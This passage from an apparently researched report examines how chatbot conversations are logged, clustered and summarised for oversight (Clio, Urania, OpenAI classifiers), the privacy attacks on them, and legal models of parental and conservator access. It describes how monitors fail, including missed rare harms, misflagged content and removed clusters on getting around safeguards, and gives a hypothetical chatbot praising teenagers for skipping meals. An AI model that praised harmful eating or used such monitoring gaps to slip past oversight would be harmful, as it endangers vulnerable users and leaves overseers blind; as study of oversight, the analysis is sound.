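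A log is also valuable after something goes wrong. Suppose the insurer discovers that it wrongly rejected 40 claims because of one clause in a policy. The log could show whether the assistant misread the clause or staff ignored a correct answer, and which other customers received the same wrong decision. Aggregate statistics would not help, and an alert would help only if someone had foreseen the mistake.

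Leaks are a third reason. If an employee pastes a file of customer records into the wrong chatbot, the company needs to know which customers to warn. A data-loss rule might have prevented the leak, but once it has happened, the company can identify those customers only from the text or the file.

Retention makes this case harder to settle. OpenAI's log goes back only 30 days, so an insurer that discovers a leak after six weeks will have no record of it unless it has been downloading the log all along. Anthropic advises companies that must keep chats after staff delete them to export the text beforehand. A cautious company therefore has a reason to copy everything early, and Nora's mother's question may stay for years in an archive where she can't delete it. Courts can also demand such archives, as one did with OpenAI's own logs.

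But none of these needs requires managers to browse their staff's conversations. A company could keep the archive closed until it had a specific reason to open it, and require two people to approve each search. If investigators searched for the numbers of the 40 rejected claims instead of reading everything Nora's mother typed in March, they probably wouldn't see her question about Nora. European data protection law supports this approach by requiring companies to limit why they use personal data and how long they keep it.

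### What staff take elsewhere

Staff who know that their employer can read their prompts may ask less, much as the student in Owasso stopped looking up personal questions on her school laptop. The unasked questions that harm an employer are often about work. A new claims handler who doesn't understand a clause might rather ask the assistant than admit it to her supervisor. If she thinks the supervisor reads the log, she may guess instead, and a customer may lose a payment. Leaving conversations about health or family out of reports wouldn't reassure her, because the question that embarrasses her is about her job.

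Other staff may switch to a personal account. If Nora's mother asks about her daughter on her own phone, she gains privacy and the insurer comes to no harm. But the monitoring, which was introduced to prevent leaks, could cause some if a colleague uses his own account to summarise a customer's medical report. The insurer would then have no contract with the provider that covers the data, and no log to consult if it leaked.

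It is hard to tell how often monitoring leads staff to use personal AI accounts by counting the staff who have them. They may use them because the company offers no assistant, because they prefer another model, or because they already had an account. To find out whether monitoring plays a part, a company could start logging prompts in some departments several months before others and compare how much outside AI the two groups used.

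Purview can record visits to AI sites on computers the company manages, but not on an employee's own phone. If logging led staff to use their phones instead, the company would see fewer visits to outside chatbots and might conclude the policy was working. An anonymous survey before and after logging begins would be a better check, provided staff believed it was anonymous.

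## Clio and other systems that report only aggregate patterns

Companies that run chatbots also want to know what people use them for, and they have far more conversations to study than any employer. Anthropic built Clio so that its analysts could learn this without reading the conversations. The analysts see groups of similar conversations, each with a title, a short description and a count. Like an employer's usage dashboard, Clio hides groups that are too small, but it shows what people asked for as well as how often.

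### From a conversation to a count

Suppose the company behind Nora's chatbot uses a system like Clio, which samples her conversation about her history essay and missed lunches. A small language model reads the whole conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what the user wanted and in which language. Anthropic calls these answers facets. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so it might write that the user asked for help with a history essay and wondered whether skipping meals was harmful.

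Other software turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, so Nora's might end up among the history essays, where her question about food would not be visible. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, cover several topics.

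Clio then drops every cluster with too few users or conversations. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day of Clio's release that Anthropic aimed for at least 1,000 users per cluster. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads 50 of the summaries, plus 50 similar ones from outside the cluster for contrast, and writes a title and description without private details. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that could still identify someone. Another step uses a model to group the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings. Anthropic put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

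### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Anthropic tested Clio partly on invented conversations, whose topics it already knew, and partly by having people check a sample of the results.

| Question | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does Clio put conversations under the right broad topic? | 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages | 94% correct (guessing would give 5%) |
| Does it do so for harmful topics? | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% correct |
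| Are the summaries accurate? | 200 real conversations | 96% accurate |
| Do conversations belong in their clusters? | 5,904 assignments | About 97% do |
| How many original conversations contain private information? | 5,000 real conversations | About 10% |
| How many summaries do? | The same 5,000 | About 1.5% |
| How many cluster descriptions do? | Clusters from the same 5,000 | None found |

Anthropic thinks the score for harmful topics was lower partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic test conversations about them. Most of the inaccurate summaries came from long conversations that each covered several topics, where the model left out some of what the user had asked.

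The privacy results depend on another model, which rated each text from 1 (identifies a person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic made the privacy-violating examples by inserting invented details such as names and addresses into harmless descriptions, which makes them fairly easy to recognise. The final result is also based on few clusters. If they averaged 100 conversations each, there were only about 50, and a fault affecting one description in 200 would have had a 78% chance of not appearing.

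### What analysts found with Clio

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from one week in October 2024. More than 10% were about building websites and apps, and more than 7% were about education. Analysts also found uses they might not have thought to look for, such as interpreting dreams, preparing for disasters and counting the r's in "strawberry". Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about caring for the elderly.

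Clio was especially useful for catching abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each request was acceptable on its own, so a system that judged conversations one at a time would have allowed them all. Staff noticed the network because many accounts were asking for nearly the same thing. They also found groups of accounts producing sexual role-play from a shared template, and people reselling access to Claude.

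Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. Claude rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and analysts compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements included the missed translations and wrongly flagged CVs that Anthropic had reported. The classifiers had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude's ratings can be wrong too, so analysts can use a disagreement to decide where to look, but not to determine which system made the mistake.

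### Aggregates for one reader, accounts for another

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the company uses "a different version of Clio" to enforce its rules.

| | Research | Safety enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Drops small clusters | Yes | No |
| Checks descriptions for private details | Yes | No |
| Links results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers and the public | A few authorised staff |

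A member of the safety team who sees a cluster titled "incite hateful behavior", for example, can in some cases read the conversations behind it. In 2024 Anthropic did not let Clio's results trigger a ban without a person looking first.

This arrangement makes sense, because Anthropic could not have banned the spam network from a count alone. But the privacy of the research version therefore depends on settings and staff permissions rather than technical limits in the software. A company could use the same method to give a government or a school the names of the users whose conversations make up a cluster. Civil liberties experts whom Anthropic consulted raised the question of government access to the data. A user can't tell which version has processed a conversation.

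### A pattern shared by 40 people

Suppose a chatbot has praised 40 teenagers for skipping meals, and their conversations form their own cluster. If the system drops clusters with fewer than 1,000 users, nobody outside the safety team will learn that this one existed.

They might instead fall into a larger cluster, say one of 6,000 conversations titled "Give advice on diet and weight loss". The model that writes the description reads 50 randomly chosen summaries. The chance that at least one of the 50 comes from the 40 teenagers is about 28% (1 − (1 − 40/6,000)^50). If one does, the model will probably still leave it out, because its instructions are to describe most of the cluster.

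Common problems can also go unreported if the sample is small. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same share of conversations showed these signs, a sample of 250,000 conversations from different users would include about 375 of them, too few to form a cluster if the minimum is 1,000 users. The sample would need about 667,000 conversations to reach that minimum, and about 3.3 million to reach a minimum of 5,000.

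An overseer can't use a report of aggregate patterns to find a single person in crisis. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio isn't suited to rare events, including a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent. If a report shows no cluster about eating disorders, some users may still have mentioned them.

Aggregates are more useful for judging the chatbot. If 10,000 users a month ask about skipping meals, an auditor could learn how often the chatbot suggests seeing a doctor, and whether that rate changed after an update.

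### Outside researchers use the tool

In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design studies with it. A laboratory at Stanford studied how people divide work with Claude, one at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much time Claude saves programmers (Anthropic, 2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo.

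The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only clusters and totals. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect users' privacy, its own confidential information and the accuracy of the research, or to remove tips for breaking its rules. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked. This arrangement gives researchers more access than they will get under Adam's Law, which gives them none of their own, but it depends on Anthropic continuing to offer it.

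Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. They had two weeks, $1,000 of Claude credits and an offer of more. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the specialists couldn't identify anyone, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project from its distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in response. That will protect users better, but it will also hide more patterns like the one shared by the 40 teenagers.

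### Why removing names is not a guarantee

As with employers' reports, a description without a name can still identify someone to a reader who knows enough about them, and readers can sometimes work out a total that the company meant to hide. Anthropic counts working out a hidden total as a breach of privacy only if the total reveals something about an identifiable person.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could extract a personal fact from Clio's output. The researchers built their own copy of Clio and ran it on 1,000 real conversations from a public collection, adding invented medical conversations one at a time. The attacker knew an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions.

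When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the patients. An attacker who guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22%, so much of the 39% did not depend on the output. In a stricter version, the attacker answered only if a description revealed a disease. This happened for 17% of the patients, and every answer was correct.

The risk fell as the number of conversations grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and again answered only if sure, the leak affected 26% of patients in a set of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a set of 10,000 and 2% in a set of 100,000. The attacker's answers were still always right. A 2% risk is low for any one user, but a company with millions of users can't dismiss it.

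The model that checks descriptions for private details did not help. Across four families of models, Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease, and it flagged none. It gave more than half the top score for privacy, and its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that age and gender are common facts. This is compatible with its 98% score in Anthropic's test, where the bad examples contained details it can recognise, such as names and addresses. It misses what a reader could infer from an age, a gender and a symptom together.

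Some features of the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The invented patients stated their age, gender and illness plainly, which many real users don't do. The minimum cluster size was 50, far below 1,000. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped design a rival system with stronger privacy guarantees. None of these points accounts for the checker's failure.

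### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the problem before they published. The company commented on how realistic the attack was, acknowledged that such attacks pose a risk, and said it was looking at better filtering and tighter access to Clio.

In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic considered whether an outsider could plant conversations to influence the clusters, and called this possible but far too difficult for the reward. The outsider wouldn't know what the researchers were asking or which dates they were studying. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large pool and then get past human reviewers.

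Annamalai and colleagues answered that researchers who take part in a study, or people they know, could know its design. They also pointed out that malicious groups already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. The first objection is reasonable, because Anthropic's argument that attackers wouldn't know the question doesn't apply to someone who helped write it. Anthropic did consider a dishonest researcher, but only one who misuses the design of the study. The specialists at Imperial College couldn't settle the matter, since they worked from clusters Anthropic had already produced.

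Anthropic is probably right, though, that the attack would be hard for an ordinary outsider to carry out. The two sides disagree partly about what a privacy test should measure. Anthropic asks whether a realistic attacker would succeed, while Annamalai's team thinks a test is most informative if it assumes a stronger attacker than anyone expects to meet.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds no matter who the attacker is. An analysis is differentially private if removing any one conversation would barely change the probability of its published results. Software achieves this by adding random noise to the counts before anyone sees them.

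Let x be a set of conversations that includes Nora's, and x′ the same set without it. Let M be the analysis and E any result it might produce, such as a report that mentions fasting. The analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of sets in either order and every E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the odds of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise. The number δ (delta) is an allowance, often 0.00001 or less, for unlikely results that break the limit.

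Suppose someone thinks there's a 10% chance that Nora's conversation is in the data. The table shows how high the published results could raise that estimate if δ is zero.

| ε | One conversation can multiply the odds by at most | Highest possible confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 25 | 72 billion | Practically 100% |

With ε at 1 or below, the results reveal little about whether Nora took part. At 25, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection, although an attacker may learn much less in practice than the limit allows. A company that says it uses differential privacy without stating ε has therefore left out the most important number.

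The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other conversation in the data. It also holds after any later analysis of the results, including by a better AI model. Clio has no equivalent guarantee. Anthropic says such a guarantee is difficult to apply to a system that writes rich descriptions.

### Urania

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) proposed a way to provide that guarantee. Their system follows Clio's outline but changes what information the final summary can use.

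Urania starts in the same way, with a model that summarises each conversation and software that converts the summary into numbers. A differentially private method then chooses the centre of each cluster, and the software assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. Finally, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters that appear too small.

For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of conversations and labels each one with up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone. If a model picked a revealing keyword for Nora's conversation, the noise would limit how much that conversation could affect the result. Clio relies on its models to leave out private details, whereas Urania's guarantee would hold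 even if a model failed to follow its instructions.

Choosing the centres, measuring the clusters and counting the keywords each use up part of the privacy allowance. If each step has an ε of 1, the whole analysis has an ε of 3, which means that adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 20.

### What the guarantee costs

Noise distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. Because each conversation can contribute as many as five keywords, setting ε to 1 for the keyword step adds noise that changes each count by about 5 on average. A keyword that appears in 300 conversations will still look common, but one that appears in three could come out as eight or below zero.

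The fixed list also limits what an analyst can discover. An analyst using Clio might read that people wanted explanations of research on cancer immunology, while one using Urania might learn only that a cluster concerned "cancer", "research" and "treatment". If a dangerous new diet spread among teenagers under a name that wasn't on the list, Urania might report only "food" and "health". Liu and colleagues offer private ways to build the list from the conversations, but a word that only a few people use probably still wouldn't appear on it.

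Some of the results may also be false. If noise makes an empty cluster look large enough to keep, Urania gives it random keywords. This protects users, because an attacker can't be sure that a cluster describes anyone, but an overseer can't be sure either.

*SHIP* (2026), which describes a later system and compares it with Urania, points out that earlier private methods are also limited because they mostly count one feature of a conversation at a time. A health department might learn how many conversations were about food and how many took place after midnight, but not how many conversations about food took place after midnight.

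Evaluations of Urania's usefulness are mixed. Google researchers have since applied it to people's requests for AI images, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that evaluators in the original tests preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without the guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues, however, say that even with weak privacy settings, Urania loses substantial information, for example by covering fewer topics. Both can be true, because a summary can read well and still leave out a topic.

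Annamalai's team also tried their attack on Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. These settings give almost no formal privacy guarantee, so much of the benefit probably came from the false diseases that the noise added to the descriptions.

The guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person, so it is weakest for the users who confide most. If Nora had 30 conversations about food and ε were 1, together they could multiply the odds by e^30, or about 10 trillion. A company could protect each person instead, but it would have to add more noise or count fewer of each person's conversations.

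### OpenAI's fixed labels

OpenAI used a different design for its large 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. No researcher read the messages. According to Annamalai and colleagues, a tool called Privacy Filter first removed identifying details, and five classifiers then gave the conversations predefined labels. One classifier had 333 labels. OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

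A classifier of this kind is mostly a written instruction to a language model. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of public conversations, prints one for judging whether a message seems to be part of someone's work. The model must answer 1 for messages like "rewrite this HR complaint" and 0 for messages like "does ice reduce pimples?"

Labels reveal less than Clio's descriptions, because a label such as "health" can't include anything Nora wrote. But with labels, researchers can count only what they thought of beforehand. Nobody would have created a label for counting the letters in "strawberry", and the spam network that Anthropic found might have appeared only as a slight rise in "writing".

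Fixed labels are not completely safe either. Combining 24 topics with 333 other labels would give 7,992 possible pairs, some of which would describe very few people. OpenAI's minimum of 100 users is meant to prevent this. Annamalai and colleagues think a determined attacker could get around the minimum, but they didn't try to.

OpenAI's research on emotional use of ChatGPT shows that software can link a person's records even if nobody reads them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), classifiers searched the conversations of heavy voice mode users for signs of emotion. OpenAI also surveyed these users through a pop-up and matched each person's answers to the classifiers' results by user identifier. It needed this match to learn whether people who said they were lonely talked to ChatGPT differently. But a user who hears that no human reviewed her conversations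 might wrongly assume that nobody had linked them to her.

### How labelling errors distort the totals

A small error rate can badly distort the total for a rare problem. Suppose 0.2% of conversations involve disordered eating, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 1.2% of all conversations, nearly six times the true figure. If the true share then doubled, the reported figure would rise only to about 1.4%, and a health official might mistake the increase for random variation.

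An analyst who knew the error rates could correct the total. With r as the classifier's recall and f as the share of other conversations that it mislabels,

true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f).

But to measure r and f, someone has to read a sample of conversations and decide which ones really concern disordered eating. A rule against reading any conversations protects users, but it also prevents this correction.

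Anthropic warns researchers about errors of this kind. Its instructions call for cluster titles that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice". If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is. It also says that its published accuracy figures apply only to topic labels, not to labels for Claude's behaviour or users' feelings, both of which the Oxford group was studying.

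### What an outsider takes on trust

An overseer who receives only aggregates can't check them against the conversations. The Stanford, Oxford and METR researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But people use chatbots more casually in WildChat than on Claude.ai, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the originals. It withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

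The overseer must also trust the company's choice of which conversations to include. Anthropic left out business customers and people who use Claude through other companies' software. For METR's study, it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data. These choices are defensible, and Anthropic disclosed them. But if a company left out the accounts it had banned and didn't disclose this, its chatbot would look safer than it was, and the overseer couldn't tell from the totals.

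Anthropic's staff also reviewed every cluster before the researchers saw it. They removed or edited 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's (not counting the withheld question) and 1.8% of METR's, and gave brief reasons. Some of the changes hid ways of getting around Claude's safeguards, and those clusters would have been especially useful to an outsider assessing how well the safeguards work.

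Clio uses Claude to label Claude's own conversations, so the labels may repeat Claude's mistakes. If Claude praised Nora for eating a light dinner, a related model may not label that praise as harmful. The report would then undercount harmful advice. A company could reduce this risk by having a person or another company's model label part of the sample.

Regulators could have the labels checked without seeing everyone's conversations. As with Meta's topic lists, an auditor could test the labels on conversations whose subjects she already knew. She could also read a few hundred real conversations, with names removed, to estimate how often the labels were wrong. The users whose conversations she read would lose some privacy, but everyone who relied on the totals would know how far to trust them.

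Researchers can also collect conversations without the company's help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) used conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers applied OpenAI's published topic categories and checked the labels against human judgements, so they could compare their results with OpenAI's and see where the company's account was incomplete. But donors choose to take part, and people who have told a chatbot something they hide from their families are probably the least likely to donate the conversation.

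## Teenagers' medical records and adults under guardianship

Doctors, courts and legislators had to decide how much a parent or guardian may see long before chatbots existed. American privacy rules let parents read most of a teenager's medical record but keep some parts from them. English judges have tied parents' rights to how well a child understands a decision. For adults who can no longer manage their affairs, an American model law lets a court-appointed conservator learn whom they wrote to without reading the messages.

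### When parents can read a medical record

HHS, the US health department, explains that a parent is usually a child's "personal representative" under the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American health information law. This lets the parent use the child's rights, including the right to see the record. If Nora's mother asks the family doctor for Nora's file, the doctor normally has to provide it.

The rule (45 CFR 164.502(g)) has three exceptions. Each applies only to information about a particular kind of care, so the parent can still see the rest of the record.

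| When the parent is not the representative | How it might apply to Nora |
|---|---|
| The law lets the child consent to the care alone, and she does | Her state lets 15-year-olds seek counselling, and she sees a counsellor about her eating |
| A court, or someone else with legal authority, makes the decision | A judge decides on her treatment |
| The parent agrees that the child and the doctor may talk in confidence | Her mother lets the doctor discuss the missed lunches with Nora alone |

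A doctor can also refuse to recognize a parent as the child's representative if the doctor reasonably believes the parent has abused or neglected the child, or that access could endanger the child. The CHATBOT Act's April text has no such exception.

The first exception depends on state law. All 50 states let minors consent to some care, according to *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*. *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* reports that the information states protect usually concerns sexual and reproductive health, mental health or substance use. If a state expressly requires or forbids showing a record to parents, HIPAA follows the state's law.

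These exceptions mostly give control of the information to whoever controls the decision. A mother who must consent to her daughter's operation needs to know about it, but a mother with no legal say in her daughter's counselling doesn't need the notes. This reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody consents to any treatment when Nora asks a question and gets an answer. If her mother's consent to the account counted as the decision, her mother would control all the information in it.

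The third exception applies more easily to AI conversations. A parent who links a ChatGPT account and accepts alerts without transcripts has roughly agreed to a confidential relationship with an exception for danger.

In December 2025, HHS's Office for Civil Rights told health providers that it would prioritize enforcing parents' right to see their children's medical records. Its letter, *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025), gives the example of a 16-year-old who can lawfully consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection. The clinic may be able to withhold the record of that treatment from her parents, but not the rest of her file. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* points out that the letter changed no law. Still, a hospital that shows parents too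 little now has more reason to worry about a penalty.

### Gillick and the "dwindling right"

In 1980 Britain's health department advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of several daughters, wrote to her local health authority to forbid this, and later sued. The Court of Appeal sided with her in December 1984. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

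Lord Scarman, in the majority, reasoned that parents have rights over a child so that they can protect the child, and that those rights give way once the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to make the decision. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Denning, who had called a parent's power a "dwindling right" that begins as control and ends as little more than advice.

The test depends on the decision as well as the child. A 15-year-old can easily understand what it means to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman thought that to consent to contraception, she must also understand the emotional consequences of a pregnancy and what the decision means for her relationship with her parents.

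Lord Fraser said that before treating a girl without her parents' knowledge, a doctor must establish that she understands the advice, refuses to let her parents know, and is very likely to have sex with or without contraception. The doctor must also establish that her health is likely to suffer without contraception and that treatment is in her best interests. The doctor must always first try to persuade her to tell her parents.

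The Court of Appeal had preferred a fixed age of 16, partly because it makes the law certain. Lord Scarman replied that children grow up gradually, so a rigid limit would be artificial. A company with millions of teenage users will also prefer fixed ages, because it can't interview each user as a doctor would. It could still reduce a parent's access in steps, for example from full logs at 12 to topic summaries at 14 and only alerts at 16. Age is a crude substitute for understanding, but these steps would come closer to the Gillick principle than giving the parents of an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old the same log.

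In 2004 another mother, Sue Axon, asked the courts to narrow the ruling. She wanted doctors to inform parents before advising a child under 16 about contraception, infections or abortion, unless informing them might harm the child's health. The High Court of Justice refused in 2006. One of the judge's reasons was that a girl couldn't know at the start of an appointment whether the exception would apply to her, so she might leave early or never come.

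That reasoning also applies to the broad warning Adam's Law requires, because Nora can't tell whether missed lunches count until she has mentioned them.

Confidentiality for English teenagers isn't absolute either. Under the guidance the judge upheld, a doctor can disclose a risk serious enough to outweigh the young person's privacy. In all but the most exceptional circumstances, the doctor must first consult the young person and offer to help them tell someone themselves. A chatbot company could do the same for problems that develop slowly. It might give Nora a day to raise the lunches with her mother before sending an alert. The delay would be too dangerous if a teenager were threatening suicide that night.

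### Patient portals and shared passwords

Many American hospitals give parents partial access to a teenager's medical records through patient portals, websites where people read test results and message their doctors. A parent can have a proxy account that shows the child's record. From an age between 10 and 16, depending on the state, most health systems also offer teenagers their own account. The hospital can then leave confidential care out of what the parent sees.

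This separation works only if parents use their own accounts, and many don't. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* examined 3,429 teenagers' accounts at three academic institutions. Guardians had used more than half of the accounts that had sent messages. The share was higher for 13- and 14-year-olds than for 17- and 18-year-olds. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* cites an estimate of guardian use as high as 76%, and reports that proxy accounts existed for only 0.3% to 10% of teenagers who had their own account.

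Many of these teenagers probably shared their passwords willingly so that a parent could book appointments. But a mother who logs in to move a dental check-up can also see a pregnancy test result. The researchers identified guardians from the messages they sent, so they would have missed parents who read the records without sending any. The figures also don't cover hospitals' mistakes, such as putting a confidential note in the parent's view.

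Hospitals can also hide too much. According to HIPAA Journal, the Center for Individual Rights, a law firm, complained to HHS that Fairview Health Services refused to show parents the portal records of children over 12. The civil rights office replied that HIPAA lets parents see these records. The December 2025 letter tells providers to change default settings that improperly keep parents out, even though blocking everything is simpler than separating a teenager's counselling notes from her record of a broken wrist.

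A chatbot company would find the separation even harder. A medical record consists of visits, tests and prescriptions, and staff usually know what each was for. Nora's remark about lunch is in the middle of a conversation about a history essay, so software would have to sort her messages one by one. If it hid 98% of messages on protected subjects and Nora wrote 50 such messages, her mother would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98^50, assuming independent errors).

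Password sharing would also defeat any of the designs for chatbots. ChatGPT may send Nora's mother only alerts, but if she knows Nora's password, she can read every conversation still in the account.

### Catalogue and content

An adult who loses the ability to make decisions may have a guardian, who usually makes personal and medical choices, or a conservator, who manages money and property. Some people have both, and the roles vary by state. Under HIPAA, a guardian with broad authority over an adult's health care can generally see the whole medical record. Someone whose authority covers only one decision, such as whether to use life support, can see only the information relevant to that decision.

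Emails and online accounts come under different rules. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (2015)*, or RUFADAA, is a model law for states to adopt. Arizona has enacted the act's section on conservators almost word for word (Arizona Legislature, *Disclosure of digital assets to conservator of protected person*). Utah's version also covers guardians (Utah Code, *Disclosure of digital assets to conservator or guardian of protected person*, 2025).

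RUFADAA separates a catalogue of communications from their content. The catalogue identifies each person the user communicated with, their electronic address, and the date and time of each communication. The content is the substance or meaning of the communications.

| Who asks the company | Catalogue | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Executor of a dead user | Yes, unless the user or a court has prohibited it | Only if the user consented or a court orders it |
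| Agent under a power of attorney | Yes, normally | Only if the power of attorney expressly grants it |
| Conservator | Yes, with a court order that covers digital assets | Only if the user allowed it or a court specifically grants it |

A conservator must send the company a written request and a copy of the court order, and may have to show that the account belongs to the person in their care. A general order to manage someone's property isn't enough to get the catalogue, and an order that covers digital assets doesn't automatically cover the content. The commissioners explain that people under conservatorship may keep some right to privacy in their personal communications.

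Directions that the user gave through a company's online tool normally override the user's will or power of attorney, which overrides the company's standard terms. The company doesn't have to hand over anything the user deleted, even if it could recover it.

Conservators also owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, and can't use their access to impersonate the user. The CHATBOT Act's April text puts no such duties on parents.

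If a conservator asks for only part of an account, such as every email about money, the company can object that sorting the messages would be too burdensome. A court can then order the company to release everything, only messages from certain dates, or nothing. It can also have everything sent to the judge to read in private. Reviewers at OpenAI and Meta also read flagged conversations before a parent gets an alert, but unlike a judge, they work for the company.

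### A conservator asks for chatbot conversations

Suppose Ruth, who is 79 and has dementia, talks to a chatbot most nights. She asks about her pills, talks about her late husband, and gets help with messages to a man who says he needs money for a flight. After she sends him $8,000, a court makes her son Daniel her conservator and gives him authority over her digital assets. The order doesn't mention the content of her communications.

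Daniel first asks Ruth's email provider for the catalogue. It lists 64 messages to an address he doesn't recognise, which is enough to make him suspicious. He then asks the chatbot company for one too. RUFADAA counts a business as a person, so this catalogue might list the company several hundred times, with the date and time of each exchange. Daniel would learn that his mother is often awake at three in the morning, but nothing about the man. A catalogue is useful for email because it shows who the other people are, whereas every entry in the chatbot catalogue would name the same company.

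Whether Daniel can get the text depends on how a court classifies it. If Ruth's chats are the content of electronic communications, he needs her earlier consent or a more specific order. But a court might decide that typing to software is more like writing a document than sending a letter. The chats would then be ordinary digital assets, like her photographs, and the company would have to give Daniel all of them under the order he already has.

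RUFADAA's definition of content is based on federal communications law, so the answer may depend on how courts apply that law to chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses the federal Stored Communications Act as a limit on subpoenas for chat logs, and such a limit favours treating the logs as protected content. The law firm Perkins Coie says the related question of whether the Constitution protects chats from warrantless police searches remains open.

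RUFADAA also has no level of access between the catalogue and the content. A list of topics describes the substance of a conversation, so if Ruth's chats are protected, even a list of only "Money" and "Travel" probably would be too. An alert that his mother was discussing payments to a stranger would be enough for Daniel to call the bank, and he wouldn't need to read what she said about his father.

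Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, which creates a problem the drafters could hardly have foreseen in 2015. If Daniel opened Ruth's account and typed "What have I told you about money?", the chatbot might summarise months of conversations. The ban on impersonating the user probably covers this, but the company would have trouble telling that Daniel was typing.

The tablet may give Daniel easier access to Ruth's chats. Under RUFADAA, a conservator with authority over someone's belongings can open any digital asset stored on them. Ruth's privacy would then depend on where the app stores her chats, which she never knew. If it saves them on the tablet, Daniel can read them without asking the company or returning to court. If it keeps them only on the company's servers, the rule doesn't clearly help him, even if the tablet displays them at a tap.

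Daniel could also ask the company to close the account. He would need only general authority over Ruth's property and a good reason, so it may be easier for him to end her conversations than to read them. Closing the account would stop the chatbot from helping with the messages, but Ruth would also lose its companionship at night.

Ruth could have avoided much of this by leaving instructions while she was well. She might have signed a power of attorney that let Daniel see conversations about money and medicines but not those about her husband. In 2015 a company could reasonably have said that sorting conversations by topic was too burdensome. A language model can now do it quickly, although it would misclassify some.

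In practice, many families never address the legal question. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that caregivers often use portals on behalf of older patients. Daniel, for example, may have known the PIN for his mother's tablet for years.

### What teenagers say they would tell a doctor

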